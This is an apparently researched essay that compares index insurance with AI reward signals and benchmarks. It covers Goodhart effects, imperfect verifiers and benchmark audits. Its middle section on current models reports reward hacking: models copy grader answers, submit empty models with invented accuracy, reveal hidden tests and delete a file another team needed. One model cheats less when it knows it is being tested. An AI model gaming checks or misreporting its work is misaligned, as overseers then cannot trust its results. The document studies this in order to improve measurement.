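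El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw from this a rough warning against being too selective. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are fairly common. A correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting no less than about the top half, and 0.99 no less than the top 14 percent. Selecting only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

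In the power-law example, stricter selection first raises average quality, then lowers it, but only back to the level of random choice. If excellent work is more common at the extremes than large errors are, a very high score is still a sign of good work.

Without the independence assumption, however, selection can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the largest errors accompany the worst outcomes, so stricter selection makes the average outcome worse without limit. Reward hacks can resemble this case, since an empty program that passes every test combines the lowest quality with the largest error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goals and errors were normally distributed, they found that the goal kept improving even as its correlation with the measure faded, provided that the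 goal varied more than the error. In their heavy-tailed example, selection drove the goal to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants. The measure underestimated how strongly users would become attached to what they had already seen. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure and the true goal correlated at 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539 on the true goal. They don't treat this toy example as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that even when a measure correlates highly with the true goal overall, the option it ranks first can do badly on that goal.

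### Does harm always follow?

Optimising a proxy doesn't always make things worse. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a world with two valuable features, x and y, and limited resources, so that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. True value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Maximising the proxy pushes x to about 4.25 and y to its minimum of zero, for a true value of about 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if both features start at 3, but a slight rise from 4 if both start at 2. The harm depends on how much y there was to lose, since y ends at zero in both cases.

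Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most reported cases of reward hacking have been benign. In their model, an agent that acts at random is also fairly safe, because it takes competence to cause a catastrophe. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

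Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, so they want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a stopping point, but only with a reliable bound on the proxy's error. In the example with three answers, a penalty of about 0.04 works best, but finding that value requires knowing the true quality of every answer.

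### What current models do

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. When asked, the models disavowed this behaviour and correctly answered that users didn't want it, so METR doesn't attribute it to misunderstanding.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-style computing tasks that they could complete honestly, but some models took shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records, but it found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model. It read the checking program, saw that it never opened the model, and submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures.

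The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks in 0.6 percent of runs. This comparison is the most direct evidence here that training on rewards increases hacking, though other parts of the two models' later training also differed. Some models with rates near zero did worse on harder versions of the tasks, where honest work took more effort.

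Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, the model's submissions included code that revealed hidden tests. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

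Newer AI models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures this by running AI agents through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan reported cheating rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 percent.

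A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 percent). These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a cheating rate is itself a proxy, and that a model may behave better when tested than in ordinary use.

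### Repetition, speed and outcomes nobody observes

A crop insurance contract usually produces one result a season, so a rare flaw may never matter. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 triggers a flaw in an automatic test and earns full marks for bad work. With one attempt a year, this would happen about once in 10,000 years. In a training run with a million scored attempts, it would happen about 100 times, even if the model learned nothing from them. In practice, each reward makes the behaviour more likely, so it may soon stop being rare.

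Speed can also help the developer, who can stop training after noticing a faulty test, fix the test and start again from an earlier version of the model. An insurer generally has to honour a contract until the season ends, and in Malawi the correction took months.

But somebody has to notice when the proxy is wrong. A farmer knows when the crop has failed, and researchers can count dead animals or weigh a harvest to see what the index missed. Some AI tasks allow a similar check. Thaman, for example, recalculated the correct results outside the model's reach, so bad work could be detected even if it had received a passing score. It is much harder to check whether an explanation is honest or whether advice will turn out well years later. A user who believes a persuasive but false answer has no reason to complain, and may even rate it highly. If those ratings then train the reward model, the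 error becomes part of the next proxy reward.

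## Which insurance practices would improve measurable objectives for AI?

Insurers and the economists who study them have to work with indices they can't perfect. Five of their practices have counterparts in AI, where developers need reward signals to train models and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure the results. The evidence that these practices would help AI varies a good deal.

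| Insurance practice | AI counterpart | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report missed losses and false payouts separately, especially for the worst years | Report how often good work fails and bad work passes, especially on tasks that drive training | Training experiments |
| Check that buying beats not buying | Check that training beats leaving the model alone | Training experiments, but mostly theory for limits on drift |
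| Audit selected areas | Send selected tasks to experts | Audits that found many errors, without a comparison with random review |
| Recheck the index when farming changes | Recheck the measure when tasks or models change | Good evidence of the problem, one small experiment on a remedy |
| Tell buyers what the contract leaves out | State what a score leaves out | Analogy, with a few examples |

### Which way do the tests err?

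A single accuracy figure does not show the direction of the errors, and neither does a correlation for a crop index. Suppose a set of tests passes 95 percent of correct programs and 5 percent of wrong ones, and a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy tasks and 1,000 at hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 300 | 20 |
| Correct attempts that pass | 285 | 19 |
| Wrong attempts that pass | 35 | 49 |
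| Share of passes that are correct | 89% | 28% |

The tests are equally accurate in both columns, but on the hard tasks most of the programs that pass are wrong. Anyone who wants to use those programs needs the figures in the last row, and calculating them requires both error rates and an estimate of how many attempts are correct.

Training depends instead on whether correct answers are more likely to pass than wrong ones. In the mathematical model of training on pass-or-fail rewards in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), correct answers become more common as long as this is true, and random errors only slow training down. The difference in pass rates is 90 percentage points in both columns, so training should work on the hard tasks too. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) checked this by reversing test results at random while training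 a model on short Python problems. Reversing all the results for a problem 20 percent of the time lowered the average score by less than 1 point, though the margin of error allowed for a loss of almost 3.

Real tests tend to repeat the same mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit or avoid. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems, which can be checked perfectly, and built particular mistakes into the checker. When it marked correct answers in a common format wrong, the models switched to other formats and eventually did about as well as with the perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stopped improving at a lower level. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the models wrote imitation code and made up its output.

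The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Accepting them on only one side let fewer wrong answers through at first but led to worse results, apparently because the models learned to aim too high or too low. Rejecting correct answers can also have lasting effects. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Its score recovered, but the switch to Chinese would still be a problem for a developer who wanted English answers.

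These mistakes were artificial, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for real ones in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training AI systems to repair software. Each task describes a problem, and hidden tests from the original repair determine the reward. Two AI systems judged whether each test required something that the description didn't mention. The researchers counted an error only if an AI system could also write a reasonable alternative repair that failed the test. Among tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74 percent had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20 percent of tasks it sometimes solved.

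Errors in index insurance matter most in years with large losses, but tasks that a model never solves barely affect its training. A developer should therefore first look for errors in the tasks that the model learns from. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all of them fail. Flawed tasks that the model never solved made up 11 percent of these comparisons, but less than 1 percent of the comparisons it could learn from. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved made up almost 20 percent of the useful comparisons. One of these tasks was to add a warning about an outdated feature. All eight attempts did so, but only the two that reproduced the original wording passed.

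When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on tasks that passed their audit, it solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks on one separate benchmark and 2.7 more on another than when they used the original collection. The audited collection also contained more difficult tasks that the model could eventually solve, which may explain some of the gain.

There is less evidence that catching wrong work improves training, although developers have more reason to fear undeserved rewards. About a quarter of the repairs that passed in SWE-Gym were wrong. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of these, and the model's benchmark scores didn't detectably change. But the benchmarks' tests also pass some wrong repairs, so the scores couldn't show whether the model was writing fewer of them.

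In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short Python problems, rewarding them with either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred harder ones. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but on new problems the two versions of the main model finished only 0.2 points apart. The share of wrong programs among those that passed didn't grow during training.

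This is compatible with the collapse in the arithmetic experiment, because a password like "python" works on every problem, while the wrong programs that passed in Zhang's experiment had ordinary bugs that differed from problem to problem. The models were also very small and trained only briefly, so a more capable model might still find a trick that works on every problem.

Stricter tests can also reject correct work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 8.3 to 2.1 percent, but the share of correct programs that passed fell from almost 100 to 90 percent. If 20 of 1,000 attempts were correct, the share of passes that are correct would rise from 20 to 47 percent. If 300 were correct, it would rise from 84 to 95 percent. For the same loss of a tenth of the correct programs, stricter tests therefore raise this share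 much more on hard tasks, where few attempts are correct, than on easy ones.

Reporting errors by direction requires knowing which work is correct. Zhang and colleagues could run every repair and use two AI systems to judge it, but they still couldn't determine whether another 37 percent of the passing repairs were correct. There may be no way to test an essay or a piece of advice by running it.

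### Does training beat leaving the model alone?

By Clarke's condition, insurance at a fair price is better than no insurance only if a payout is more likely after a loss than at other times. Rad and colleagues' condition has the same form, requiring that a pass be more likely for a correct answer than for an incorrect one. Training also costs money, as an insurer's markup does, so a reward that is only slightly informative may not be worth using.

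The most direct check is to compare the trained model with the original on tasks outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for each of their task collections. The table gives the percentage of benchmark tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
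| Original collection | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original collection without the never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited collection | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited collection with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the original collection helped on one benchmark and made almost no difference on the other. Dropping the never-solved tasks, a common shortcut, produced the highest reward during training but the smallest average gain on the benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the worst collection. (Scores varied by several points between runs, so the order of the close results is uncertain.)

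The scores also depend on when training stops. Zhang and colleagues chose the best point in each run using a separate set of 100 tasks. On that set, the model trained on the original collection reached 52.5 percent after 30 steps and fell to 48.0 percent by step 80.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar decline when they used an AI judge to predict test results instead of running the tests. With a small judge, the model's true score rose from 0.49 to 0.70, then slipped to 0.65 while the judge's scores kept rising. In the single run they tried, training with even this poor judge was much better than no training, but stopping earlier would have been better. A model's score can also decline without a faulty reward. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.66 to 0.51 although its reward came from running the tests.

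Stopping training when a separate score peaks is simpler than Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, but it fails if that score leaves out the same things as the reward. Choosing the best of many stopping points also favours lucky results, as choosing among many crop indices does, so the final score should come from tasks that weren't used to choose the stopping point.

Another safeguard is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that this penalty makes training more stable but can't correct for a reward that favours wrong answers. It also holds back useful changes, so its value depends on how good the original model was. Zhang trained the small Python models without this penalty and saw no growth in undeserved rewards, but the experiment doesn't show what a penalty would have added.

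An improvement over the original model doesn't prove that the reward is sound. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which even random rewards made some models better at mathematics, so they compared the collections with each other as well as with the original model. These comparisons also miss any harm that the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, a trained model might solve more tasks but be worse at admitting its mistakes.

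### Spending expert time where it counts

Checking a measure takes judgement more reliable than the measure, and the experts who can provide it are expensive. The conditional audits proposed for rice insurance in Tanzania would save money by measuring a harvest only when farmers dispute the index. AI developers can likewise use a cheap filter to decide which tasks experts should review.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes such a review of SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these and a researcher made the final decision, while five software engineers reviewed the same tasks separately. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete repairs pass.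 The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. The cheaper review, by the agents and the researcher, was therefore most likely to miss undeserved passes.

No expert examined the 445 tasks that the filter let through. Checking a random sample of them would have shown how many faults the filter had missed. Zhang and colleagues checked such a sample of 79 tasks that their audit had cleared, and found two in which a test rejected correct repairs.

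How reviewers select tasks also determines which errors they can find. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier review, in which engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because one of the company's models often failed them. They found serious flaws in 59 percent of the 138. Examining failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it can't reveal wrong work that passes every time. The 59 percent also applies only to the tasks they selected, and the flawed tasks they found make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

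Zhang tested a way to find undeserved passes before training begins, using little compute. For each Python problem, the untrained model writes 16 programs, and a developer counts how many pass the weak tests but fail the demanding ones. This count closely predicted on which problems failing programs would later be rewarded, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Experts could start with the problems that have the highest counts. But the demanding tests were sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined the rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed bugs in only 48 percent. The method also requires a set of demanding tests, which a developer could use for training instead.

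When work can't be tested by running it, a judge has to filter it, and AI judges can be weak. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent.

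With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the pairs on which researchers were most likely to agree. Before discussion and without filtering, their estimated agreement was only 53 percent. So experts can be an unreliable standard too, and a developer may need to pay for several of them and for time to discuss their judgments.

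*Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models did barely better than chance at judging research pitches in management. Training models on journals' publication decisions improved their judgement. But publication is a proxy for good research, so a model trained this way may learn the journals' mistakes too.

A judge can also err almost entirely in one direction. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, correctly labelled every sound proposal but only 5.4 percent of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it correctly labelled 56 percent of the weak proposals and 74 percent of the sound ones.

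Suppose a developer has 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are weak, and experts review only those that this model marks as weak. With the standard prompt, they would see 11 of the 200. With the aggressive prompt, they would review 316 proposals and find 111 weak ones, almost twice the 63 or so they would find in 316 picked at random. The other 89 weak proposals would still go unreviewed.

A weak judge can also save only a limited amount of expert work. Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and others that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. So the saving is smallest for models as capable as any available judge, which is where developers need it most.

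### Rechecking after the models change

The insurance model for Malawi went wrong after farmers switched to faster-ripening maize. AI measures can go out of date more quickly, because developers keep releasing new models and giving them harder tasks. In the invented example, moving from easy tasks to hard ones lowered the share of passes that were correct from 89 to 28 percent, even though the tests stayed the same. A developer who measured that share only on the easy tasks would greatly overestimate how many passes were correct on the hard ones.

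SWE-bench Verified became less reliable over time in another way. OpenAI released it in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. By February 2026, all the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they must have seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting in training from the software's release notes.

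OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80 percent of the tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. It may have remembered details that the task descriptions left out, or the tests may have accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

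A reward signal can go out of date within a single training run. In the arithmetic experiment, the checker that accepted approximate answers was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Egashira and colleagues tried using the perfect checker on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step mostly solved the problem where the faulty one had made training stall, but only slowed the collapse where it had made performance collapse. Using it on half the steps prevented the collapse.

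This is the closest thing to a direct test of rechecking, and the result is encouraging, but it depends on a perfect checker. In most cases the models also kept the trick that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning. Their answers improved, but the faulty checker was still useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Developers may need to recheck AI graders with every new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and developers could test it by having people regrade a sample of the model's answers.

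Replacing a measure also means that scores on the old and new versions are no longer comparable. Insurers face the same problem when they change weather stations. Running both measures on the same models for a while would show how much of a change in scores comes from the measure rather than the models. A developer has more reason to look for faults in a measure that lower its own models' scores than for faults that raise them, so it helps if someone else does some of the checking.

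### Saying what a score leaves out

A measure can be accurate and still cover only part of what people want. A coding score might come with a statement like this: "The model passed 80 percent of 731 tasks. Reviewers judged about 30 percent of the tasks faulty. The tests don't check whether the code is secure or easy to maintain." The last sentence serves the same purpose as telling a farmer that a drought policy won't pay for a flood.

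Some AI researchers already write this way. Zhang and colleagues named their audited collection SWE-Gym-Verified, and they explain that "verified" doesn't mean people checked every task. AI systems did the checking, and two of the researchers reviewed a sample without seeing the AI systems' verdicts. Of 45 test requirements the AI systems had called unfair, both researchers agreed with the verdict on 33. Of 15 repairs the AI systems had called wrong, one researcher agreed on 10 and the other on 12. Readers can see from these figures that the verdicts are useful but far from certain.

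Companies sometimes add such statements late. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and six days later added a warning to it that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

Reported scores can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of the same model. The reported hallucination rate, or how often a model makes things up, was 4.2 percent in the early copies and 2 percent about two hours later. The figure for the previous model fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, so the new model's rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. Readers need the test's version, its settings and a record of corrections to tell whether a model has improved or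 the measurement has changed.

Nobody appears to have tested whether such statements lead people to make better decisions about AI, so the case for them rests on mixed evidence from insurance. In the Borena trial, personal advice helped herders only when sales agents earned more if customers followed it. Similarly, a careful note about a benchmark may achieve little if developers still win customers and investors with the headline score. A stronger approach, modeled on the proposed quality standards for index insurance, would require a measure to pass a test before anyone relies on it, but people would first have to agree on the test.

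Disclosing what a measure leaves out is also less useful in AI training than in insurance. A farmer who learns that a policy excludes floods can buy less of it, but a training algorithm uses only the score. Disclosing that the tests ignore security won't make the code any safer unless a developer adds a security test or has someone read the code.
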